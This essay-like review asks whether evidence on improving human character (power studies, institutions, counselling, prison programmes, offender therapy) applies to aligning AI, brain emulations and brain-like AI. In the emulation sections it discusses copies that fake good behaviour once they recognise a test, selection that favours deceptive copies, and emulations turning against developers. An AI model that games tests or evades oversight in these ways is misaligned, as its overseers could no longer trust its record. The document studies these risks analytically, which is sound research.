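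Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if morality mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. On that view, power brings out people's existing character rather than corrupting it. But DeCelles's team studied the feeling of power, while Bendahan's leaders had actual control over other people's pay, so Bendahan's less hopeful result probably deserves more weight. Neither study comes close to testing the effects of great power, because a leader in an experiment controls only a small sum for an hour or so.

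### Can institutions replace good character?

If people behave well largely because of their situation, a society may do better to maintain its rules and customs than to try to improve everyone's character. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this argument to AI. Developers usually try to train a model to satisfy individual people's preferences. Human societies, it argues, use custom, argument and formal institutions to settle which acts are acceptable and then bring people's behaviour into line, rather than giving everyone the same desires. It therefore proposes AI agents that can recognise and follow the norms around them, training that rewards models for justifying their behaviour in ways that stand up in debate, and human juries to oversee what models do.

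Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems currently lack the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. A client can trust an accountant she has never met partly because he could lose his licence, his friends or his liberty for cheating her. An AI may have nothing comparable to lose. Supervision changed the diplomats' behaviour because any traffic warden can recognise a badly parked car. Voudouris and colleagues expect human supervisors to struggle with AI, because their attention is limited and AI increasingly does work that they lack the expertise to check.

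The main objection to relying on institutions is that people have to run them. An audit of a Brazilian mayor, for example, works only if the auditor refuses a share of any stolen money. James Madison, who did much to design the American constitution, wrote in 1788 that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. But that same year he told Virginia's ratifying convention that no form of government could secure liberty without some virtue in the people.

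A 2008 experiment supports Madison's second point. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had students in 16 cities play the Public Goods Game with an added rule that let players pay to fine each other. In Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly fined those who gave little, and contributions were high. In Athens and Muscat, players often fined those who had given the most, and the rule did little to raise contributions. The rule was the same in every city, but its success depended on whom the players were inclined to punish.

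A society with institutions can still get by with fewer good people than one without them. Not every mayor needs to be honest if enough auditors are, but those auditors must also be willing to confront wrongdoers even when they lose something by it. In the study of 15 games, the people who shared most were not especially likely to have this willingness. Training an AI to be kind and helpful might therefore not make it a good auditor.

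People also differ in their weaknesses, so a bribe that tempts an employee may not tempt the auditor. Copies of a single model would share most of their weaknesses, so having one copy check another would add less protection than having one person audit another.

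## Programmes that made behaviour worse

Most of the programmes that failed had little effect, but a few seem to have made people's behaviour worse. Researchers ran randomised trials of a counselling scheme in Massachusetts, prison visits for teenagers and preschool classes in Tennessee. For two treatments for adult offenders, one in England and Wales and one in Ontario, they could only compare treated men with similar untreated men, so unrecorded differences between the groups may explain those results.

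### Counselling, prison visits and preschool

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician at Harvard, started the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to test whether a steady adult friend could keep boys from poor districts out of trouble. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics, such as health and aggressiveness, and paired those who were similar. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The counsellors visited about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their parents. Wartime shortages forced the team to drop all but 253 pairs in 1942 and to stop the counselling in 1945.

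Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced almost all the men, who were by then about 47. The treated men were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have heart trouble or high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. They also had less prestigious jobs.

The many bad results are not independent evidence, because a man who drinks heavily is also more likely to be arrested, fall ill and lose a good job. The randomisation was also imperfect. For example, the team put brothers in the same group, and 31% of the treated boys had an absent father, compared with 23% of the others. Welsh and colleagues checked death records again when 446 of the 506 men had died. The median age at death was 69 in the treated group and 70 in the other, and the risk of early death did not differ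 significantly, so the earlier difference in deaths may have been due to chance. Welsh and colleagues could not examine whether the treated men committed more crime in old age.

The evidence of harm is stronger for Scared Straight. In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences at Rahway in New Jersey began telling visiting teenagers, often shouting, how brutal prison was. A 1978 documentary made the visits famous, and other states copied them. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine American experiments on such visits, with 946 participants, and concluded that the visits did more harm than doing nothing.

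One of the experiments had faulty randomisation and another lost track of many participants. Without those two, the 2022 edition of the review gives an odds ratio for offending of 1.68, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.58. If 40% of teenagers would have offended anyway, about 53% would do so after a visit, though the trials were small and the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 63%. Selective publication is unlikely to explain the apparent harm, because it usually makes a programme look better than it is.

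Tennessee's state preschool programme is a more recent case. It takes four-year-olds from poor families for at least five and a half hours a day, in classes of up to 20 with a qualified teacher and an assistant. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children who had applied to preschools that had too few places and allotted them at random. At the end of the preschool year, the children who attended were ahead on early school skills. A year later they had lost most of that lead, and by sixth grade, at about age 12, they had lower test scores than the children who had missed out. They had also broken school rules more often, and the gap had grown each year.

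The effect on serious offences, such as fighting, theft and bullying, is less certain. The estimated increase was no more than about three percentage points, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers estimated missing records. School records also depend on what teachers choose to report. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a large public programme would repeat the success of the Perry Preschool, where children attended for only half as long each day and a teacher visited every family weekly. Durkin and colleagues suggest that adults have to control a room of 20 four-year-olds so closely that the children get little practice at controlling themselves, but nobody has tested this. Most of the untreated children whose parents the researchers interviewed had stayed at home with a relative or another carer, so the trial mainly compares preschool with care at home.

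### Two treatments for adult offenders

From 1992, prisons in England and Wales offered men convicted of sexual offences a course of cognitive behavioural therapy called the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme. Groups of eight men met for about 180 hours. They gave accounts of their crimes, questioned the beliefs that had led to them and did exercises meant to increase their empathy for victims. *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017) compared 2,562 men who started the course with 13,219 who did not, matched statistically on 87 factors, including previous offences. Over an average of 8.2 years, 10.0% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the matched men. For offences involving indecent images of children, the figures were 4.4% and 2.9%.

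The matching did not account for how strongly a man is attracted to children or to violence, which may be the best predictor of sexual reoffending. Staff considered signs of such attraction when allocating places, so the treated men may have been more dangerous from the start. Mews and colleagues calculated that the harm would no longer be statistically significant if a hidden factor raised both the odds of treatment and the odds of reoffending by 48%. To hide a real benefit of two percentage points, the factor would have to raise both by 122%. An increase of 48% is quite possible, and one of 122% much less so. The study is therefore good evidence that the course did not achieve its purpose, and weaker evidence that it made men more dangerous.

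The founders of the therapeutic community at Penetanguishene, a secure hospital in Ontario, hoped that mentally disordered offenders would learn empathy by taking responsibility for each other. Patients therefore largely ran the programme themselves, with little staff supervision. They could not leave it. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) describes groups of naked patients who spent up to two weeks in a sealed room, fed through tubes in the wall. Staff gave psychopathic patients LSD and alcohol to break down their defences.

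*Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) looked back at 176 men who had spent at least two years in the therapeutic community. The study matched most of them by age and criminal history with untreated men, who had typically gone to prison, and checked police and hospital records covering an average of ten years. The table shows how many men committed another violent offence.

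| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic | 77% | 55% |
| Not psychopathic | 22% | 39% |

The researchers did not choose who was treated, and they had to judge who was psychopathic from old hospital files. Courts and doctors may have sent men to hospital rather than prison for reasons that also affected their later violence. Such selection is a weaker explanation for why psychopathic patients did worse than their matches while the other patients did better.

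### Testing the explanations

The best-known explanation for such harm is peer contagion, in which members of a group reward each other's misconduct. For example, a boy might tell his counselling group how he stole a bicycle, and the others' laughter might matter more to him than the counsellor's disapproval. In 1999 Thomas Dishion, McCord and François Poulin reported that the harm in the Cambridge-Somerville study was concentrated among boys who had gone to summer camp more than once, where they had weeks to impress other boys. They also described an American trial in which troubled teenagers who met in groups later smoked more and, according to their teachers, behaved worse than those who did not. But the Cambridge-Somerville study did not assign boys to camp at random, and most of its counselling was one-to-one.

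Mews and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened among the sexual offenders. A man who hears seven others describe similar crimes may come to see his own as less unusual, and the men may exchange contacts. The increase in image offences fits this idea, since men can easily tell each other where to find such material, but nobody recorded what the men learned from each other.

Peer contagion fails as a general explanation. Violent men at Penetanguishene lived together for years and supervised each other, which is almost ideal for contagion, yet the patients who were not psychopathic became less violent than the men they were matched with. In Monrovia, therapy in groups of 20 men, many of them criminals, was followed by less crime ten years later. Therapeutic communities also had the best results in the prison trials that Beaudry and colleagues pooled. Putting troubled people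 together is evidently not enough to make them worse, and the effect may depend on whose approval they want. Many of the counsellors in Monrovia had been criminals or fighters themselves, so the men had reason to care what they thought.

A different kind of explanation is labelling, where adults single out a boy as a future criminal. Teachers may then watch him more closely, other parents may keep their children away from him, and he may come to see himself as a criminal. Cabot's team recruited about as many average boys as difficult ones so that having a counsellor would not mark a boy as delinquent. The treated boys still did worse, which counts against labelling, although neighbours may have taken the counsellors' visits as a sign of delinquency.

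In Tennessee, an extra year in school gave staff more time to identify children as needing special education, and children tend to keep that status for years. By sixth grade, 11.7% of the preschool group had that status, compared with 8.4% of the others. Even if the label harms behaviour, a difference of about three percentage points can't explain much of the programme's effect on behaviour. Labelling may matter more in the courts. In 2010, Petrosino and two colleagues pooled 29 experiments and found that young offenders who went through the courts reoffended slightly more than those whom officials released or sent elsewhere for help. A court case can also mean detention and missed school, so the label may not be the cause.

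The timing of the harm to the Cambridge-Somerville boys doesn't fit well with McCord's suggestion that they had come to depend on their counsellors and could not cope when the help stopped. If they had, they should have been in most trouble in the few years after the counselling ended in 1945, when the average boy was about 16, but the follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no increase in crime. Fast Track supported children for ten years, and its participants had fewer arrests than the control group soon after it ended. Dependence also can't explain the harm from a single prison visit.

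The most worrying explanation is that treatment teaches manipulative people to manipulate better. After two years of discussing feelings, a swindler may know what remorse sounds like and which worries make people trusting. This would explain why only the psychopathic patients got worse at Penetanguishene. Skeem and colleagues describe two other studies that seem to support it. Robert Hare and colleagues followed 278 men from English prisons, some of whom had taken short courses in social skills and anger control. Among the most callous and manipulative men, 86% of those who took a course were reconvicted within two years, compared with 59% of those who didn't. In Ontario, sexual offenders who scored high for psychopathy and behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely to commit another serious offence as the other men in the study.

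Both studies are weaker evidence than they seem. Hare's team found a similar pattern after ordinary classes and job training, which are unlikely to teach a man much about exploiting people. A longer follow-up of the Ontario men, with more complete records, did not confirm that good behaviour in treatment was a bad sign. Skeem and colleagues studied 871 psychiatric patients in the United States and found that psychopathic patients who got enough ordinary outpatient treatment became less violent, as other patients did. At Penetanguishene, staff punished and isolated psychopathic patients more often than the rest, and the men they punished most were more likely to reoffend. Harsh treatment may have made these men more likely to reoffend, or the most dangerous men may have received the most punishment.

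The idea that treatment teaches manipulation therefore remains unproven, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on how well someone talks about other people's feelings. The same caution applies to an AI trained to discuss ethics, because the training could improve its arguments without changing its behaviour.

### Why the harm went unseen

Most people involved in these programmes thought they were helping or being helped. McCord's *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (1978) reported that about two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questions said the counselling had been good for them. Some remembered their counsellors with great affection. But the men couldn't know how their lives would have gone without a counsellor, whereas McCord could estimate the average effect by comparing them with a similar group who had been assigned no counsellor by the coin toss.

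Success stories are easy to find even when a programme does harm. MMU PERU's *Scared Straight programmes* describes a 1999 documentary that revisited teenagers from the original film and presented many of them as having stayed out of trouble. If the visits raise offending from 40% to 53%, nearly half the teenagers will still not offend, and many of them will credit the visit.

The harm may also be too small for staff to notice. If the English and Welsh course did cause two more reoffenders in every hundred men, that is about one extra reoffender for every six groups, spread over eight years. Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2017) pointed out that the great majority of treated men were not reconvicted of a sexual offence, so a therapist would mostly have known of successes. An evaluation published in 2003 followed men for only two years and found reconviction rates of 2.6% with treatment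 and 2.8% without. In the later study, the gap was only 0.2 percentage points after two years but 2.1 points after seven.

A test at the end of a course can be misleading too. The Mental Elf's *AWARE and INSPIRE* describes a trial in English secondary schools in which lessons called The Guide improved pupils' knowledge of mental health by 0.26 standard deviations in the short term. Nine to twelve months after the lessons ended, these pupils reported slightly more emotional difficulties than pupils who had not taken the lessons (0.09). The lessons may have made them unhappier, or just more willing to describe themselves as unhappy.

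Weak studies may miss harm. Guzman-Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues examined 120 studies of school mental health programmes in *Scoping review*. Five of the 15 most rigorous studies reported that something had got worse, but only two of the 75 weakest did. One programme, meant to prevent depression, made teenagers less helpful and considerate. Some of these results may be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the rigorous and weak studies. Such harm is therefore probably more common than the published record suggests.

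## Brain emulations: inherited character, testing and copying

Even in the Cambridge-Somerville study, the two boys in each matched pair were different people, and nobody could undo the counselling. With brain emulations, researchers could treat one copy of a person, leave another copy alone, and compare them. If the treatment did harm, they could go back to a version saved beforehand.

### How far away emulation is

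To emulate a brain, scientists need a map of its connections, recordings of how its neurons behave, and a computer model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete maps exist only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. In humans, scientists have imaged about one cubic millimetre in enough detail to see individual connections, and have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its neurons. Recordings are further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and the best recordings of a worm with about 300 neurons cover half of them.

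A map also omits much of what a model needs. Mineault explains that it shows how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong or fast they are. In one of the fly videos of September 2026, a virtual fly played a rhythm game. Its maker had trained the model on a single piece of music, and the model made little use of what the fly could see.

*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far to simulate a human brain. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. The team had to guess the wiring from a medical scan far too coarse to show single cells.

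The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect to emulate a fruit fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, and a human in a few decades. Schons's optimistic date for a human is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any particular person.

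Many people therefore expect general AI, which could do nearly all human intellectual work, to come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) predicts such AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even with its help, a human emulation would probably take at least another year. Scientists would have to grow neurons for one to three months before each round of experiments, test the method on a mouse, and then slice and image a human brain. Partial progress toward emulation may also speed up ordinary AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that AI developers could borrow useful ideas from the brain long before anybody had a working emulation.

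### Choosing whom to scan

An emulation of a particular person would begin with that person's memories, habits and loyalties. Its makers would therefore first have to decide whom to scan, and in theory this choice matters more than any treatment. Suppose a committee rates 1,000 volunteers, and its ratings correlate at 0.6 with how prosocial the volunteers really are. Hartshorne and May's five tests of helpfulness matched children's reputations about that well. The top-rated volunteer will typically score 3.2 standard deviations above average. Part of that score is luck, so the best estimate of the volunteer's real disposition is 0.6 × 3.2 = 1.9 standard deviations above average. Few treatments tested on people have moved them by more than 0.5 standard deviations.

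In practice the advantage would probably be smaller. Known methods of mapping all of a brain's connections destroy the brain, so few people would volunteer while healthy. A skilled manipulator might also get a very high rating, and the committee would mostly be judging how people had behaved when others could still stop them.

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, thinks that nobody would be a good enough choice for an upload, which is an emulation of a particular individual. He argues that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires. Stalin had human desires, and people would not need locks or police if everybody gave their neighbours' interests the same weight as their own. Uploads would be no more aligned with each other than people are, and one that made itself much cleverer than the rest could dominate them. Dearnaley concludes that we would need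 a trustworthy AI to police the uploads. If so, emulation can't solve the alignment problem, because it would be safe only after the problem had been solved.

Dearnaley is right that a copy of a person is not automatically safe. But his standard is very high, because he counts an agent as aligned only if it has no selfish desires. An upload as decent as a good judge might still be useful in a job with limited powers. A reader replied that scientists with complete access to an emulated brain could edit, test and monitor it, and might end up with something better aligned than an unfamiliar artificial network. The reader also admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on something like a human mind.

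### Small errors that change a personality

Choosing a good person helps only if the copy stays like the original. A scan captures the brain at one moment, but experience keeps changing the connections between neurons, so an emulation also needs the rules for those changes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes these learning rules as the greatest uncertainty. Microscopes can follow a small number of connections in a living animal for weeks, but the methods that map every connection destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch how connections change across a whole brain. Most existing models keep the connections fixed. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory.

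Slightly wrong learning rules might be harder to notice than missing ones. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while small chemical changes can alter a person's mood, memory and way of thinking. An emulation with faulty learning rules could therefore talk sensibly and recognise its family, yet gradually come to resemble someone who had taken a drug for years. Most models also omit chemical signals such as serotonin, on which many psychiatric drugs act.

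The drug trials offer some reassurance, since a year of sertraline had no clear effect on men's violence. But a living brain adjusts to a drug in many ways, some of which an emulation might lack. A short test would not be enough, because an emulation that behaved normally for a simulated week could still have a different character after a year.

### Shulman's proposal

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of AI, proposed using copies to test and improve an emulation's character. Developers would start from a saved version of the emulation, so every copy would begin with the same motives and loyalties. They would put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, such as an apparent chance to steal without being caught, and examine the running software for signs of disloyalty.

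Next, the developers educate thousands or millions of copies in different ways and test the results. They use the copies that do best as the template for the next round and delete the others. The developers can also alter the software to imitate the effects of a drug, an operation or a genetic change. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might be improvements.

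Lastly, the developers return the copies to a saved state before experience can change their values. If a fresh copy replaces each one after a week of work, no copy is more than a week of experience away from the version they tested.

Resetting would largely solve the problem of fade-out. In the first trial of Becoming a Man, the effect on arrests did not outlast the programme. Developers could save an emulation on the last day of a course and start each copy from that point. A benefit that lasted a month would then be enough if each copy worked for a week. Resetting would also limit the damage from faulty learning rules, because small errors would have little time to build up.

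The drawback is that a copy can't learn from what happened last week. A judge hearing a two-year case, for example, has to remember the evidence. Shulman would let a copy learn what a longer job required and then save it again. But the saved version would have had new experiences, so the developers could no longer assume their earlier tests applied to it.

Shulman wrote mainly about competition. He argued that groups of copies willing to be deleted for a shared aim, which he called superorganisms, would outcompete emulations that wanted to survive. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one loyal person. Depending on who that person was, the copies could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Shulman therefore recommended carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations.

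In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that shared values cost more to maintain than Shulman assumed. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A firm that kept returning to a single version would lose many of those improvements. People have also been evolving to work in loyal teams for a very long time, so Hanson suspects that making them even more loyal would weaken something else, such as their mental agility. He thinks contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

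Hanson's reply is a good reason to doubt that one person's copies would take over the economy. It matters less to the question of whether testing and resetting can produce trustworthy workers, because an organisation that needs a hundred honest auditors might accept slower innovation. Contracts, like institutions for people, also need someone honest to enforce them.

### A trial with copies

Suppose a course in honesty has a true effect of d = 0.15, about the average effect in the omega-3 trials, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. In a trial with people, each group needs about 15.7 / d² participants, which is 15.7 / 0.0225, or roughly 700. The trial has to be this large because people differ from one another far more than the course changes them.

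Now suppose they use pairs of copies of one emulation. Both copies in a pair start from the same saved state and spend a simulated month in the same job, with the same temptations, but only one takes the course first. Each pair has a different job, and we can assume honesty varies as much between these jobs as it does between people. Within a pair, the outcomes should be very similar, because the same person is facing the same situation. If the two scores correlate at 0.9, most of the variation cancels out when the researchers subtract one from the other, and they need only 700 × (1 − 0.9) = 70 pairs.

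The researchers therefore need 140 copies instead of 1,400 people. None of the copies will drop out, and none in the comparison group will find help elsewhere, as families did in the English trials of nurse visits and multisystemic therapy.

The first such trials would still be very expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 of the processors used for AI, cost about $40,000 an hour and run at no more than five times human speed. At that speed a simulated month takes about six days, so running 140 copies for a simulated month would cost roughly $800 million. Running them all at once would take about 7% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026, as projected in the same analysis. Shulman's experiments with millions of copies would need far cheaper computing.

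Choosing the best of many methods would also tend to exaggerate its effect. If researchers tested 1,000 worthless courses on 70 pairs each, the best-scoring course would appear, by chance, to have an effect of about 0.17, slightly more than the real effect in the example. Small trials of preschools and prison courses became famous through the same error. With copies, researchers can easily check the winning course by repeating the trial with new pairs from the same saved state.

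The result would hold for only one person. A course that makes a conscientious accountant more honest may do nothing for a reckless one. To learn about people in general, researchers would need to scan many people and run a pair of copies of each. But the narrow result is an advantage for someone deciding whether to trust a particular emulation, who needs evidence about that individual. Human trials almost never provide it.

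### Recognising the test

A more serious problem is that a copy may realise it is being tested. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that an emulation could behave well in the laboratory to improve its chances of release. A prisoner may likewise behave well before a parole hearing without sharing the prison's aims.

Erasing a copy's memory would stop it from comparing one test with another, but it would still know that developers test emulations. If it found an unlocked safe on its first day at work, it might well suspect a test. Developers could make the tests more realistic and keep working copies uncertain about whether their work was real. That uncertainty might make the copies behave better, but through fear of being caught. Once a copy was sure that nobody could punish it, its good record would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave.

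Repeated selection could make this worse. Suppose that of a hundred copies, one is honest, ten are dishonest but recognise the test, and the rest are dishonest and fail it. Ten of the eleven copies that pass will be dishonest and good at spotting tests, and the developers may use one of them as the next template. The developers would have to look inside the emulations to tell the honest copies from the dishonest ones. They could record every simulated neuron, but they would still need to know which patterns of activity amount to an intention to deceive.

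Some situations are also impossible to stage convincingly. Real power changes many people's behaviour. Researchers can give a copy control of an imaginary country, but if the copy doubts that the country is real, they won't learn how it would use real power.

### When every copy has the same fault

Even a treatment that works as intended leaves some risk. On a hypothetical scale of antisocial tendency, people do serious harm if they score more than 2 standard deviations above the mean. If scores are normally distributed, 2.3% of people are above that threshold. A treatment that lowers everyone's score by 0.3 standard deviations would leave 1.1% above it, because the threshold would then be 2.3 standard deviations above the new mean. Roughly halving the number of dangerous people would be an excellent result for a city, but a group of 1,000 would still have about 11 of them, down from about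 23.

With 1,000 copies of one person, the average risk is the same, but if nobody knows where the original falls on the scale, there is a 98.9% chance that none of the copies is dangerous and a 1.1% chance that all of them are.

This matters most when people are supposed to check each other. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote, and each member has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least three are dangerous is about 1 in 80,000 if the members are different people whose faults are unrelated, but about 1 in 90 if they are all copies of one person. Real colleagues influence each other and often have similar backgrounds, so the first figure is too optimistic, but the gap would remain large.

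Copies would also share weaknesses that have little to do with general character. An argument or threat that works on one copy will probably work on the others, and someone who stole a copy could practise on it in private until something worked. Resetting copies would make them easier to exploit, because they would not remember earlier attempts.

Starting with a carefully chosen person should reduce the risk much more than a treatment worth 0.3 standard deviations. Nobody knows how much more, because that depends on the extreme end of the bell curve, where there is very little evidence. The point at which people become dangerous may also move. If people with great power begin to do serious harm at 1 standard deviation above the mean instead of 2, then 16% are dangerous without the treatment and 10% with it.

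The obvious precaution is to scan several people who differ and have their copies share the work. Shulman describes a similar arrangement for treaties between states that distrust each other. Copies loyal to each state would inspect sites together, and any of them could raise the alarm. Scanning several people would lose some of the convenience of copying, because developers would have to select, scan and test each person separately.

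### Alignment as a kind of uploading

A 2025 proposal would produce something like an emulation without scanning a brain. Its premise is that a person and a faster copy of that person would want mostly the same things, and it suggests that no other kind of powerful mind could be so closely aligned with someone. Developers would train an AI to imitate one person, using the person's actions and brain readings. At first, the readings would be recent enough to show what the person was about to do. Later, developers would supply older and older readings, so that the AI had to learn how the person made decisions. If the training worked, the AI would eventually amount to an emulation.

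The main difficulty is that an AI can predict people without thinking as they do, just as a detective can predict a thief without wanting to steal. An imitation that was accurate in everyday situations might therefore fail in new ones. According to the proposal, this is a technical problem that researchers can probably solve. Its stated limitations are that an emulation would drift from the original over time and that ordinary AI would probably improve faster, so the plan might work only if developers of more dangerous systems agreed to pause.

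Even a perfect imitation would be aligned with only one person. Everybody else would depend on that person's goodwill, and Dearnaley's objection would apply in full. A critic of the proposal worried that some uploads might do terrible things with enormous resources. The proposal's author suggested choosing the first people for their skill in philosophy, but the study of ethics professors gives little reason to think people with that skill would behave better than anyone else.

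### Would an emulation be more trustworthy than other AI?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that it probably will not. Researchers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a human brain, and by the time emulation is possible they will have spent far more effort on designing and testing ordinary AI. A decent person might not stay decent in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. Making an emulation smarter would be riskier still, because small chemical changes already alter people's personalities and greater intelligence would require much larger changes. Developers who only want to know what people value could ask living people or use language models trained on human writing.

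The arguments about timing and cost are strong. If ordinary AI arrives first and does the same work for a small fraction of the price, few organisations will pay for emulations unless they need a human mind. The argument about trust is less conclusive. Testing an AI extensively does not show that it passed, and a person chosen for scanning might have sixty years of recorded behaviour, some of it from before anyone had thought of emulating them. But that record comes from a life with a body, a family and neighbours who could object, so it is much weaker evidence of how the person would behave as software that can run in a thousand places at once.

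### Experiments on minds that may suffer

The features that make copies useful in experiments may also make the experiments morally wrong. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company creates in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company lets her believe that she has escaped, then watches what she does. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It uses fear and stress to discourage unwanted thoughts, and puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values survive. By the time customers can hire her, she has had about ten million years of simulated experience.

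Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story, including deception, brainwashing, deleting copies and making Emma work without pay. They don't predict that developers will treat emulations exactly this way, but the story includes most of Shulman's methods. A staged temptation requires deception, and choosing the best copies means deleting the rest. Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. Bradley and Saad think one that closely matched a human brain probably would be, and that developers should delay creating such minds until they can treat them ethically.

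One reply is that the company could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life worth living overall. Schwitzgebel, who ran the experiments on meat and ethics classes, answered that a man who punches a colleague can't excuse it by pointing out that he once helped her get a pay rise. A pleasant life for one copy also doesn't make up for what happened to another copy that the company deleted.

Consent is a better answer, at least to the objection about deletion. Shulman notes that in a survey more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might think that deleting a copy after a day's work is no worse than forgetting an evening out. They could agree to it before the scan, when nobody had altered their values. It is much less clear that they could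 agree to a staged bereavement on behalf of a copy that would grieve because it believed the death was real. Informed consent would also weaken the tests, because every copy would remember agreeing to them and would have reason to suspect that any temptation was staged.

Mistreating emulations is also a practical risk. Dearnaley expects uploads to resent being treated as slaves, as the people they came from would. A company that deceived and frightened an emulation to make it trustworthy could give it a good reason to turn against the company. Even if the company erased the memory, an intelligent copy that knew how companies trained emulations could work out what had probably happened to it.

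## Building social instincts into an AI and raising it like a child

An emulation would get its drives, good and bad, from the person its makers scanned. A brain-like AI would learn the way a brain does but wouldn't be a copy of anyone, so its makers would have to write its drives themselves. They would also have to decide how to raise it, because a mind that learns like a child would start out knowing almost nothing.

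### The part that learns and the part that rewards

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, divides the brain into two parts. The part he calls the Learning Subsystem, mainly the cortex, starts empty and learns everything a person knows, from faces to the idea of fairness. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives. It makes food pleasant to a hungry child and pain unpleasant, and these feelings teach the Learning Subsystem what to want.

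Suppose a girl shares a biscuit and her friend smiles. A circuit in her Steering Subsystem responds to the smile with a small reward, her Learning Subsystem connects the reward with sharing, and she begins to like the idea of sharing. A child without that circuit could learn just as well that sharing makes people smile, but would have no reason to care whether they smiled.

In an AI, the Steering Subsystem would be a reward function, the code that determines what counts as good or bad for the system as it learns. Byrnes thinks a kind AI would need both the right innate drives and the right experience, so a loving upbringing would work only on a mind that already had the drives. People have occasionally raised wolves or chimpanzees at home with affection and firm rules, and some of these attempts ended in terrible injuries. These are only anecdotes, but they are relevant because these animals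 had a human upbringing without a human brain.

Byrnes gives childhood a limited role, even for a mind with the right drives. When grown children move to a distant city, they drop the habits that don't suit them there, whatever their parents taught them. An AI that keeps learning would also adapt to the world it works in, which its programmers can't control. The twin studies fit this view, since they find that growing up in the same home explains little of the difference between adults. Byrnes allows for exceptions, such as religion, culture and the severe neglect in Romanian orphanages. Childhood might also matter more for an AI, because it could do something irreversible or rewrite its own code before later experience corrected it.

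A human upbringing would be slow as well. If a brain-like AI ran at 1,000 times human speed, it could have twenty years of experience in about a week, unless it had to wait for a parent to answer. A company that insisted on thousands of hours of real conversation would fall behind its competitors. Byrnes suggests that the AI might learn mostly by watching people, perhaps from videos with labels showing whom to admire. Nobody can test this yet because no such AI exists.

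### Would a loving home be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made a similar argument in his 2008 essay "Detached Lever Fallacy". A lever works because of the machine behind it, so it does nothing once detached. Parental kindness likewise works on children because evolution gave them a mechanism that responds to it. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that after the most loving childhood. Yudkowsky added that a programmer who knew how to build the mechanism would find it easier to make an AI that was kind however people treated it.

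The essay assumes that programmers would have to write any such mechanism line by line. Language models have weakened that assumption, because they learned from human writing how a person responds to an insult or a favour. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that imitating a trait is different from having it, since an AI can imitate a drunk person without becoming drunk.

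That is true of drunkenness, which depends on alcohol, but honesty depends much more on what someone does. An AI that told the truth in every situation, watched or not, would be trustworthy whatever went on inside it. The more serious worry is that the imitation may fail in new situations, as it may with an AI trained to imitate one person.

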